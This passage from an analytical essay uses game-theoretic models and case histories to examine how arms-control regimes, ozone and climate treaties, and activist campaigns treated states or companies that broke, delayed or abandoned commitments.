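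2. In 2005 it promised at six-country talks to abandon its weapons. At about the same time, American action against a bank in Macau froze some $25 million of its money. It tested a bomb in October 2006. A second agreement in 2007 shut down Yongbyon again, and the talks collapsed over inspections in the winter of 2008–09.
3. In February 2012 it agreed to stop testing in return for 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Six weeks later it launched a rocket, and the United States cancelled the aid.

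Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, complained about North Korea in 2009 that he was tired of buying the same horse twice. The description partly fits, and North Korea's behaviour resembles that of fake committers who make small amends after every breach. But under the first deal, inspectors watched Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea separated no plutonium there in that time. Each side also had evidence that the other had broken its word first, as happens when an error sets off a cycle of retaliation between players using tit for tat.

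A responder can accept such a deal if it is worth having even for a few years and if the aid stops when compliance does. Fuel oil meets the second condition because a supplier can stop shipping it. The weakness was that North Korea froze the facilities without dismantling them, so it could restart them within months.

### A threat works only if compliance is spared

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that for coercion to work, the target must believe both that it will suffer if it defies the demand and that it will be left alone if it complies. Scholars have mostly studied the first belief.

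A little algebra shows why the second matters as much. Let *B* be what a government gains by keeping its weapons programme and *H* the harm that punishment would do it. Let *t* be the chance of punishment if it refuses to disarm, and *a* the chance of punishment even if it disarms. Disarming is at least as good for the government when

(*t* − *a*) × *H* ≥ *B*.

Suppose punishment would do a government 10 points of harm (*H*) and keeping its programme is worth 4 points (*B*). If the chance of punishment is 0.9 when it keeps the programme (*t*) and 0.1 when it disarms (*a*), disarming avoids 8 points of expected harm, so the government disarms. If *a* rises to 0.7, disarming avoids only 2 points, so the government keeps the programme. It would do so even if punishment for keeping the programme were certain, since disarming would then avoid only (1 − 0.7) × 10 = 3 points. A responder playing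 grim trigger punishes an actor that has already offended whether or not it disarms, so *t* and *a* are both 1 and the threat gives the actor no reason to disarm.

The things that make a threat believable, such as troops on the border or open hatred of the target's leader, also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will end the matter. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma and traces it through the cases of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Disarming adds to the problem, because a state without weapons is easier to attack. According to Brown University's summary of the book, strong states get their way only a third of the time.

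Pauly's coding of Libya best illustrates the role of assurances. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, threats against Libya were as credible and severe as they had ever been, but assurances were at their weakest, and Libya conceded nothing on its nuclear programme. By December the threats were no weaker, but the assurances had become credible, and Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Between those dates, the UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions after Libya settled the case of the Lockerbie airliner bombing, so its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had just seen others keep their side of a bargain. Western officials had also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Pauly argues that showing a target how much you already know can reassure it, because a confession will then reveal nothing new.

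This is an interpretation of one government's motives, and the ship may simply have convinced Gaddafi that his secret had been discovered. Pauly also accepts that the assurance dilemma does not fully explain Libya's behavior, since the size of the demands better explains its resistance before 1998.

Libya's disarmament bargain lasted a little over seven years. In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians during an uprising, and in October rebels killed him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make it defenceless. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, held up Libya as the model for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials threatened to cancel a planned summit.

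The 2003 bargain covered Libya's weapons, not how Gaddafi treated Libyans, so Western governments could say they had broken no promise. Libya had also been years away from a bomb. But a government deciding whether to disarm will care less about these points than about what happened to the last leader who disarmed. Gaddafi's government had not been wholly honest either, since Libya's new rulers found chemical weapons it had never declared.

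### Iraq and Iran

Iraq had a weaker assurance than Libya. American officials said in the 1990s that they would not agree to lift sanctions on Iraq while Saddam Hussein remained in power, even if it complied with demands about its weapons. Pauly finds that Saddam and his advisers conceded less over time as they came to believe no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. An American-led invasion removed Saddam's government in 2003, and the invaders found no active nuclear, chemical or biological programme.

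Iran's case is unresolved. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). The association favours negotiated agreements and strongly opposed the war that followed. After the US withdrawal, Iran enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again on 28 February 2026, while talks were under way.

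A memorandum in June 2026 ended that war and set a 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement. It called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). A waiver is a weak assurance because the government that grants it can stop renewing it. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reports that the deadline passed without an agreement. On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal, and moved Vice President JD Vance from the talks to domestic issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

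Iran has given others just as little reassurance. It has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, in breach of its agreement with the IAEA, and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's only inspections in Iran last quarter were at an undamaged power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency does not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). In March, a member of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT (Flatoff, 2026).

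So each government can point to a lapse by the other, and neither can easily show that it would keep a new promise.

### Syria's suspension and return

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. By mid-2014, international teams had removed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some weapons, and chemical attacks continued. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, Syria's new envoy says the last documented attack was on 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell.

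In April 2021 the Convention's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. The suspension was to last until Syria had fully declared its chemical weapons and production sites, the Oman Observer reported. It was the first such sanction against any member, according to Newsday (2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic. Unlike grim trigger, the punishment had a condition for ending it, but it was too mild to make Assad meet that condition.

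Syria's next government behaved differently. Ammon News reports that by November 2025 OPCW teams had made seven deployments, inspected 23 suspected sites and collected more than 6,000 documents. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Sixty-six states joined Qatar in sponsoring the decision, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The organisation cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW.

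OPCW members appear to have relaxed their own condition for restoring Syria's rights. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain them only after the director-general reported that it had completed every required measure (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Newsday reports that Syria was rewarded partly for its willingness to destroy hidden munitions, so some of the work remained. Relaxing the condition was probably sensible. The new rulers had fought and overthrown the government responsible for the chemical attacks, so its record predicted little about what they would do. Insisting on the old condition would have penalised them for how much Assad had hidden.

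It is harder to tell what other governments will learn from the readmission. A ruler considering a chemical attack learns only that the suspension may end after someone else has taken power, which gives little incentive to wait it out.

### Managing compliance or enforcing it

Treaty specialists disagree about whether punishments such as Syria's suspension matter much. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out what became known as the managerial view. They argue that states usually keep their treaties because they negotiated them to suit their own interests and because reconsidering every obligation each day would be tiresome. They attribute most failures to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change a country's practices. They recommend clarifying the rules, requiring reports, offering help and continuing to talk. Their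 main evidence is that few treaties provide for sanctions, that states rarely use them, and that they often fail. Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a strong version of this view, in which formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply for the enforcement school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept most of these facts but reject the conclusion. Compliance is high, they say, largely because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it requires members to depart a long way from what they would otherwise do, and they argue that high compliance with shallow treaties is no evidence of how states would behave under deep ones. Where this selection effect is weaker and violations do occur, they find that self-interest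 and enforcement both play a significant part.

The labs' game shows why depth matters. Suppose each lab can choose the depth of its restraint. A depth of 1 is the restraint in the earlier examples, where the lab showing restraint loses 2 points and the other lab gains 8. Let the benefit grow in proportion to the depth and the loss grow with the square of the depth, since the first safety measures are usually the easiest.

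| Depth of the agreement | Points each per round if both keep it | Gain from one breach | Lowest δ, one-round punishment | Lowest δ, two rounds | Lowest δ, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | none below 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Almost any response deters a breach of the shallowest agreement, so an observer could easily conclude that enforcement doesn't matter. But a single round of punishment never deters a breach of the deepest agreement, which is also worth the most to both labs. Avoiding every agreement that needs enforcement would therefore give up some of the gains. This doesn't support permanent punishment, though, because most of the improvement comes from adding a second round of punishment.

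Arms control offers examples for both the managerial and enforcement schools, sometimes in one dispute. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The managerial school can cite the patient complaints and the lack of sanctions, though the enforcement school can reply that the United States had refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone.

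The seven latecomers mostly fit the enforcement school's account of depth. France and China easily kept a commitment that required little of them, while the worst violations came from Syria and North Korea, which had been asked to do the most. Neither state's violations resulted from vague wording. South Africa is the exception. It accepted and kept a deep commitment, but it had already decided to disarm for its own reasons. The managerial school better explains Syria since 2024. The new government wants to destroy the remaining weapons and has asked other members for technical help to do it safely, so threatening it would achieve little.

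*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes between whether states comply with a treaty and whether the treaty does any good. Assad's Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout its membership, yet inspectors removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it could otherwise have used. A responder who judged that agreement only by whether Syria complied would have given up its main benefit.

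### How much seven cases can prove

At least two of the seven states badly broke their commitments. Even a perfect record would prove little with so few cases, because if each latecomer had a 35% chance of breaking its word, all seven would still keep it about one time in twenty.

The states also chose whether to join, and other governments chose which of them to accommodate. South Africa joined after deciding to disarm, so its good conduct is weak evidence of what readmission would do for a state that had not decided. The United States gave India an exception for nuclear trade and refused Pakistan one, partly because India was a large market and a possible counterweight to China. India's later good behaviour may owe more to its relationship with countries that already wanted it as a partner than to the terms of the deal.

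The most important evidence about moral hazard is missing from any list of latecomers. Such a list omits governments that considered a weapons programme but dropped it because they expected lasting punishment, and governments that would have confessed if the terms had been more lenient. Counting known cases therefore cannot show which group is larger.

Evidence from inside a government can be more informative than another case. Saddam recorded many meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured the records in 2003, so Pauly can check whether Iraqi leaders expected sanctions to continue whatever they did. Nobody has comparable records for Libya, and it is unknown what happened to its government's files after the 2011 war. Accounts of why Gaddafi gave up the weapons rely heavily on the recollections of foreign officials who negotiated with his government.

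## How have climate and ozone treaties treated laggards and leavers?

Arms control has had only a handful of latecomers, but nearly every state has joined a treaty on the ozone layer or the climate, and several have missed their targets or left. Members of the Montreal Protocol responded with money and extra time, combined with limits on trade. Members of the Kyoto Protocol agreed on a penalty that no country ever bore, and the Paris Agreement has no penalties.

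### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only about two dozen countries joined at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Every UN member state now belongs.

Developing countries could delay each phase-out step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. A country that exceeded this limit before 1999 lost the delay, so countries had little reason to expand their use first and then ask for leniency. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer members, also covered much of developing countries' compliance costs.

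The protocol also bans members from trading the chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside it. This ban hurts outsiders more as more countries join. Suppose a country's trade in CFC goods is worth 5 points, spread evenly over the world, and phasing out the chemicals costs it 2 points. If a share *m* of its trading partners has joined, staying out loses it 5*m* points. Joining loses it the 2 points and its trade with the remaining outsiders, worth 5(1 − *m*). Joining is at least as good when

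5*m* ≥ 5(1 − *m*) + 2, or *m* ≥ 0.7.

If other members pay the 2 points, the country joins once half its partners have. A ten-year delay without any money works almost as well, lowering the threshold to about 55% at a discount factor of 7/8 a year. Either concession therefore lets the trade ban bring in a latecomer when fewer of its partners have joined.

India planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and members had promised to help pay for the phase-out. Members did not charge it for the lost years, and it got the same delay as developing countries that had joined at the start. In the waiting model, the trade ban and the fund made membership worth more each year than it cost, so members did not need a separate charge for lateness.

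### Russia misses its deadline

The Soviet Union had joined as an industrial country, with no delay and no right to aid from the Multilateral Fund. Russia inherited its obligations and ratified stricter ones in January 1992. Members tightened the timetable again that November, which gave Russia until 1 January 1996 to end production and use of the main chemicals. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) reports that Russia had met its earlier targets only because its industry had collapsed, and that in October 1994 it began to warn that it would miss the deadline. It later asked for up to five more years, no new trade limits, and financial help. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined it in warning of trouble. Russia also owed the fund over $54 million.

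Under the treaty's procedure for such cases, a committee of ten countries hears from the state in difficulty and recommends a response to the full membership, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the treaty. Technical advisers saw a case for doing nothing about Russia, because its companies were losing customers fast and might go out of business, ending production sooner. But they feared that this would destroy thousands of jobs across the region and be inconsistent with the help that other struggling members had received.

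The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol combined leniency with restrictions in its treatment of Russia. It gave Russia no formal extension, so no other country could cite one as a precedent. Its *Decision VII/18*, from December 1995, let Russia keep exporting to a few industrial countries of the former Soviet Union but required it to ensure that those countries did not resell the chemicals. The decision also recommended aid, which would stop if Russia left questions about its reports unresolved. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the chair recorded a consensus, following a practice that one dissenter cannot block a decision.

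The export limit worked somewhat like penance, because it took business from Russia and gave it to others. Developing countries that competed with Russia in selling the chemicals had wanted a stricter limit, so they had little reason to waive this one.

Russia's use of CFCs, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. In 1998 the Meeting of the Parties' *Decision X/26* set yearly benchmarks and a final date of 1 June 2000. As long as Russia was working towards and meeting the benchmarks, other members would treat it like "a Party in good standing". If it missed them, they would consider cutting off its trade in the chemicals.

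Russia missed the benchmarks for 1999 and 2000, but its 2001 figures confirmed that it had completed the phase-out. *Decision XIV/35* commended its efforts and imposed no sanction for the missed years. In a smaller breach in 2009, Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of a later group of chemicals to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. Members decided in *Decision XXIII/27* that no further action was necessary because Russia had changed its rules.

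The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that could help countries the Multilateral Fund excluded, released its aid in stages, each only after Russia had met conditions. Donors also ran a scheme worth about $27 million to close the factories. According to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, the companies were paid only after inspectors had confirmed the closures. The World Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years. Based on figures in the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), the project and the closure scheme together came to roughly $71 million. In return, Russia ended production of CFCs and halons, which are similar chemicals used to fight fires. It had held half the world's remaining capacity to make them.

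The World Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory and the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory. But its figures also show that Russian output of the chemicals doubled from about 14,200 tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000. The factories may have been building up stocks before they closed, or hoping that higher output would bring a larger payment. The production totals don't show which motive was behind the increase.

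### Kyoto's unpaid debt

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for 37 industrial countries for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. These countries accounted for roughly a quarter of global emissions, according to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period and lost the right to sell emission permits. Losing that right had little effect, since a country over its limit needs to buy permits, not sell them. The 30% penalty was also weaker than it looks, because over a five-year period it amounts to interest of about 5.4% a year. A country that discounted the future faster than that gained by delaying its cuts. If it also saw a one in five chance of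 never having to make up the excess, the expected interest fell to 0.8% a year.

Countries could easily escape the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding their emissions limits, because the debt was deducted from a target they had not yet negotiated. Suppose a country has a limit of 100 units and emits 120. It owes 26, which is the 20-unit excess plus a 30% penalty. If it would have accepted a limit of 95 for the next period without the debt, it can negotiate a limit of 121 instead, and subtracting the debt leaves it with 95.

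1. If it accepts 95 anyway, it may emit only 69.
2. If it holds out for 121, it can pay its debt in full and still emit 95. The other countries want it in the next period, so they may agree.
3. If it refuses any new limit, the debt has nothing to count against.
4. If it leaves the treaty before the first period ends, it avoids even a formal finding that it broke the rules.

Canada's limit under the Kyoto Protocol was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but its emissions were more than 15% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. Having to make up the excess later gave Canada no incentive to stay, but this penalty was probably not the main reason it left. The same government had long said that it could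 not meet the target, and the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, had no limit.

Before Kyoto's rules took effect, Canada and the United States were among the governments that favoured strong enforcement. They seemed to assume that some other country would face the penalties, according to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, which credits the point to a later article by Werksman. The penalties were also hard to make binding, because Kyoto's text required an amendment for that, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. A state expecting to miss its target could decline to ratify.

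The 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto throughout its first period all met their limits, nine of them only by buying permits or credits. The record is perfect partly because it excludes countries that had left. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018) notes that seven countries that had joined Kyoto declined to make commitments for the second period. Japan and Russia were among those that would not continue unless all major emitters accepted limits. The second period ran from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment setting it up came into force on the period's last day.

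A country in Canada's position would have lost trade by leaving the Montreal Protocol, and Russia would have lost aid as well. The rule that offenders cut more while others cut no less had another weakness, since all the members could gain by agreeing to waive the cuts that offenders owed. Linear Compensation was designed to avoid this.

### The United States leaves Paris, returns and leaves again

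Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and makes a new pledge every five years. A country that misses its target faces no penalty, though others can see that it missed. Harstad's model suggests that this design produces a broad but shallow agreement. Each country promises less when it chooses only its own contribution, but enough countries may join that total cuts exceed those under a stricter treaty. The model also suggests that governments moved from Kyoto to Paris because emerging economies had become too important to leave out and fewer countries could be relied on to make deep cuts regardless of what others did.

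President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement's notice periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. President Joe Biden notified the UN on 20 January 2021 that the United States accepted the agreement again, and the country rejoined on 19 February, after 107 days outside.

Other states did not penalise the United States for rejoining the Paris Agreement. The UN secretary-general warmly welcomed its return while asking for a new 2030 target and climate finance (UN News, *Secretary-General welcomes US return to Paris Agreement on Climate Change*). China's vice-premier also welcomed the return, but a foreign ministry spokeswoman compared the United States to "a truant getting back to class" (AFP, *China says climate onus on US in John Kerry talks*). Another Chinese spokesman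 blamed the United States for delaying progress towards the Paris targets (Bloomberg, *China Criticizes U.S. on Climate as Xi Meets Merkel, Macron*, 2021). These remarks lowered American prestige a little, but the United States regained every right it had given up. In April 2021 it pledged to cut emissions by 50–52% from 2005 levels by 2030.

Readmitting the United States also put pressure on Australia, another laggard. The Lowy Institute argued that the American return isolated Australia, whose government had been able to point to Trump for political cover. Forgiving one country took away another's excuse in this case, whereas the usual worry is that forgiveness encourages others to lapse.

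Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement after returning to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States was still the only country to have left, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. It then gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), a formal notice to the other members, says this withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. A future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris, and lawyers disagree on whether the Senate would need to vote again.

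The ease with which the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 probably did not cause its second exit. A penalty for returning would have fallen on Biden's government, which wanted to be in the agreement, and Trump would have had no reason to care that a later president might face it again. A firm that delays joining because it expects to be forgiven is a different case, since the firm itself gains from waiting.

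The second exit did make American promises less reliable. If each presidential election had an even chance of bringing in a president who opposes the agreement, a pledge made in 2030 for 2040 would have a one in four chance of surviving the elections of 2032 and 2036. Other states can still readmit the United States without losing much, because membership in the Paris Agreement gives it little it can abuse. They would lose more if they planned their own cuts or budgets around its pledge. Resources expects the uncertainty about American commitment to persist for the foreseeable future.

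At the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, Democrats were already promising that the United States would return again, this time "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). This apology requires no sacrifice, and it comes from people who did not order the exit. A more convincing offer would be hard for a later president to reverse, such as climate aid paid in advance or a law passed by Congress.

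Other countries have mostly carried on without the United States. At a June meeting that China hosted with the European Union and Canada, China's environment minister said the absence of some countries would not slow the process, according to the Thai news site RYT9. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the summit's main pact, records that 167 of the 194 remaining parties had submitted new pledges by 18 November. The pact failed after the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it. It lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)), and its failure had little to do with the American absence.

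UN scientists now expect 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep all their pledges, 0.1°C more than they projected a year earlier, and attribute the change partly to the American withdrawal from the agreement. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that 70% of the emission increases in 2025 came from the United States. The scientists attribute the American increases to growing electricity demand and a rebound in coal power, so leaving the agreement did not itself raise those emissions.

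### What players do when others review their pledges

Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg designed an experiment on the Paris Agreement's approach shortly before governments signed it. Players held poker chips that stood for emission cuts.

1. Each group agreed on a common goal for its pot of chips.
2. Each player pledged a contribution, then decided how many chips to put in.
3. If the pot reached a threshold, the group avoided "catastrophe" and everyone received a substantial payment. Otherwise each player got very little.
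4. Nobody knew the exact threshold, only the range in which it lay.

In some groups, players reviewed one another's pledges, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. These groups agreed on higher goals and their members pledged more than those in groups without a review. But most players contributed less than they had pledged, and hardly more than players in groups without a review, and the review did little to avert catastrophe.

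The uncertain threshold explains much of this. Suppose ten players each lose 15 points in a catastrophe, and a chip is worth 1 point to a player who keeps it. If everyone knows that preventing the catastrophe takes 150 chips and the pot holds 149, contributing the last chip saves its owner 15 points. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributing one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 percentage point. That is worth 1.5 points to the group but only 0.15 to the chip's owner, who is therefore tempted to keep it for 1 point. Barrett and Dannenberg found in an earlier experiment that groups usually succeeded when they knew the threshold and usually failed when they did not.

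A review with no consequences can therefore widen the gap between promises and conduct. Someone judging by pledges would have favored the reviewed groups, although they did little better. However, the experiment was a short game whose players could not develop cheaper technology, whereas Paris operates over decades. Nathaniel Keohane, president of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, told Inside Climate News that the agreement was starting to work as intended, through repeated targets, monitoring and public reporting. Expected warming has fallen from over 4°C, on some projections before Paris, to about 2.6°C on current pledges. Much cheaper solar and wind power would have lowered expected warming even without a treaty, so nobody can say how much Paris contributed.

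### Access for anyone who complies

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, a group of countries that would adopt a common carbon price and charge a modest tariff on all imports from outsiders. In his model, no large coalition lasted without such a penalty, and small tariffs were enough to keep one stable. An outsider could join at any time by adopting the carbon price, and the tariff would stop.

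*The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* cites Tingley and Tomz, who found little public support for raising emissions in retaliation for another country's, but significant support for linking climate cooperation to trade. The article also notes that a treaty's members need consensus to penalise each other, whereas a group of willing countries can impose a trade measure on outsiders without their consent. Outsiders tend to see such measures as less legitimate because they have not consented to them.

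No full club of this kind exists. The Climate Club that the G7 countries set up in 2022 had 36 members when it fully opened a year later, but it has no tariff and works mainly as a forum on industrial emissions.

The nearest thing to a climate trade penalty is the European Union's carbon border charge, which took effect on 1 January 2026 after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at the price EU producers pay for emission permits, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Under rules from 2025, importers start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports.

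The EU is phasing in its carbon charge on imports as it withdraws free permits from its own factories. For a product that causes one tonne of emissions, in line with the EU's benchmark, and a permit price of €80, the importer owes €2 for 2026, about €39 for 2030 and the full €80 from 2034. In 2034 the importer would owe €50 if the producer's own government charged €30 a tonne, and nothing if that government matched the EU price. Waiting therefore becomes more expensive each year, which is necessary if the charge is to stop latecomers from putting off the decision again.

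A country that ignored its emissions for 30 years before adopting a carbon price gets the same deduction from the charge as one that acted early. Membership of the Paris Agreement does not affect the charge either, so American steel faces the same rules as Indian steel.

The charge should also be credible, because the EU gains revenue from it and its producers gain protection. Unlike the parties to grim trigger, the EU has no reason to want the punishment to end. These gains also make others suspicious, and China and India have attacked the measure at UN talks as disguised protectionism. In August 2025, however, the EU promised the United States additional flexibility in applying the charge. If strong trading partners can negotiate exemptions, outsiders will take the charge less seriously, as firms do with a late fee that a regulator often waives.

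A border charge on only carbon-intensive goods also has limited reach. Suppose a country exports goods worth 200 points to a club, and complying would cost it 4 points. A 3% tariff on all those exports would cost it 6 points, so it would comply. If only a twentieth of the exports are carbon-intensive, a 20% charge on them would cost it 2 points, so it would pay the charge rather than comply. Its steelmakers may still cut their emissions, or its government may adopt a carbon price for steel alone to collect the money itself.

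### What forgiveness obtained

| Arrangement | Terms for a latecomer | Response to a missed target | What a country loses by leaving or staying out | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | The same as for early members, with aid and extra time for developing countries | Aid with conditions, close reporting, export limits | Trade in the chemicals, and any aid | Every UN member state |
| Kyoto | Negotiated targets | Repay 1.3 times the excess later | Very little | 37 countries with limits, then fewer |
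| Paris | A new pledge | None | A seat at the talks | 194 parties after the American exit |
| EU border charge | A deduction for any carbon price paid | The charge applies again | Full charge on covered goods | Applies to nearly all countries that export those goods to the EU |

The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement both forgave latecomers and leavers, and both attracted almost every country. Paris did so by requiring little. Montreal required countries to nearly eliminate a group of industrial chemicals, and they did. The difference seems to come from how Montreal treated countries that stayed outside or fell behind. Countries outside the treaty lost trade only until they joined, and members that fell behind lost aid only until they complied.

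The Montreal Protocol had an easier task than the climate treaties because CFCs went into a fairly narrow range of products, while fossil fuels power the whole economy. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, had also lost its patents and stood to profit from replacements. The political scientist Jessica Green argues that corporate power is the main obstacle to climate action, which suggests that tariffs and aid would achieve less against oil companies. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, recalls that chemical companies opposed the protocol up to its signing, disclosed few alternatives beforehand, and found many more once they knew the rules were coming.

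Barrett wants to supplement Paris with smaller treaties for particular industries or gases. Barrett's model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. Almost all the amendment's parties have met their first targets, and global production and use of the gases peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

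Help for latecomers also depends on donors meeting their own obligations. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that experts estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 members approved $695 million, or 41% to 57% of the estimated need (EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026)). A developing country that misses its next target could reasonably argue that the donors fell short first, and other members would find it hard to justify cutting off its trade.

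## When have campaigners welcomed or shut out companies with a bad record?

Members of the Montreal Protocol could cut off a lagging country's trade or aid. Campaigners have weaker tools. They can damage a company's reputation and offer to stop. Animal welfare groups have built their campaigns against caged eggs around that offer. Tobacco control advocates persuaded governments to keep cigarette companies away from health policy. Some climate campaigners want to shut oil companies out, while others hold shares in them to influence them.

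### A threat and an offer to stop

In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), David Baron and Daniel Diermeier model a campaign as a demand on a company, a threat of harm *h* if it refuses and a promised reward *r*, such as public praise, if it agrees. If the company loses *c* by meeting the demand, it gets *r* − *c* by agreeing and −*h* by refusing, so agreeing is at least as good as refusing when *c* ≤ *h* + *r*.

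This assumes that the company believes the campaigners. Suppose they would attack it with probability *t* if it refused, and with probability *a* even if it agreed, perhaps because they had thought of a further demand. Agreeing is then at least as good when

*c* ≤ (*t* − *a*) × *h* + *r*.

Apart from the reward, this is the same condition that applies to a state deciding whether to give up its weapons. In both cases, the promise to stop has to be as credible as the threat. If *c* is 6, *h* 10, *r* 1, *t* 0.9 and *a* 0.1, the right-hand side is 9, so the company agrees.

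Campaigns use up money and staff, so campaigners usually want to stop once they have won. Their threat to continue if a company refuses is harder to believe, because they could save money by giving up. Campaigners who target one company after another have a reason to keep both the promise to stop and the threat to continue, since the next company can see how they treated the last one.

The company also has to keep its pledge after the campaigners have left. It has already been praised by then, so only the prospect of a new campaign gives it a reason to comply. It complies if *c* is no more than *d* × *b* × *h*, where *d* is the chance that campaigners notice a lapse and *b* is the chance that they return if they do. With the same values of *c* and *h*, *d* × *b* must be at least 0.6.

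### Cage-free pledges and the 2025 deadline

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds campaigns against caged eggs, describes how they work in *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions*. An animal welfare group asks a company to meet about its eggs. If the company agrees to stop buying from farms that cage their hens, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of nearly 100 groups, helps it draft a plan. If it refuses, the groups campaign against it. A pledge is enough to end the campaign, however many caged eggs the company has bought in the past.

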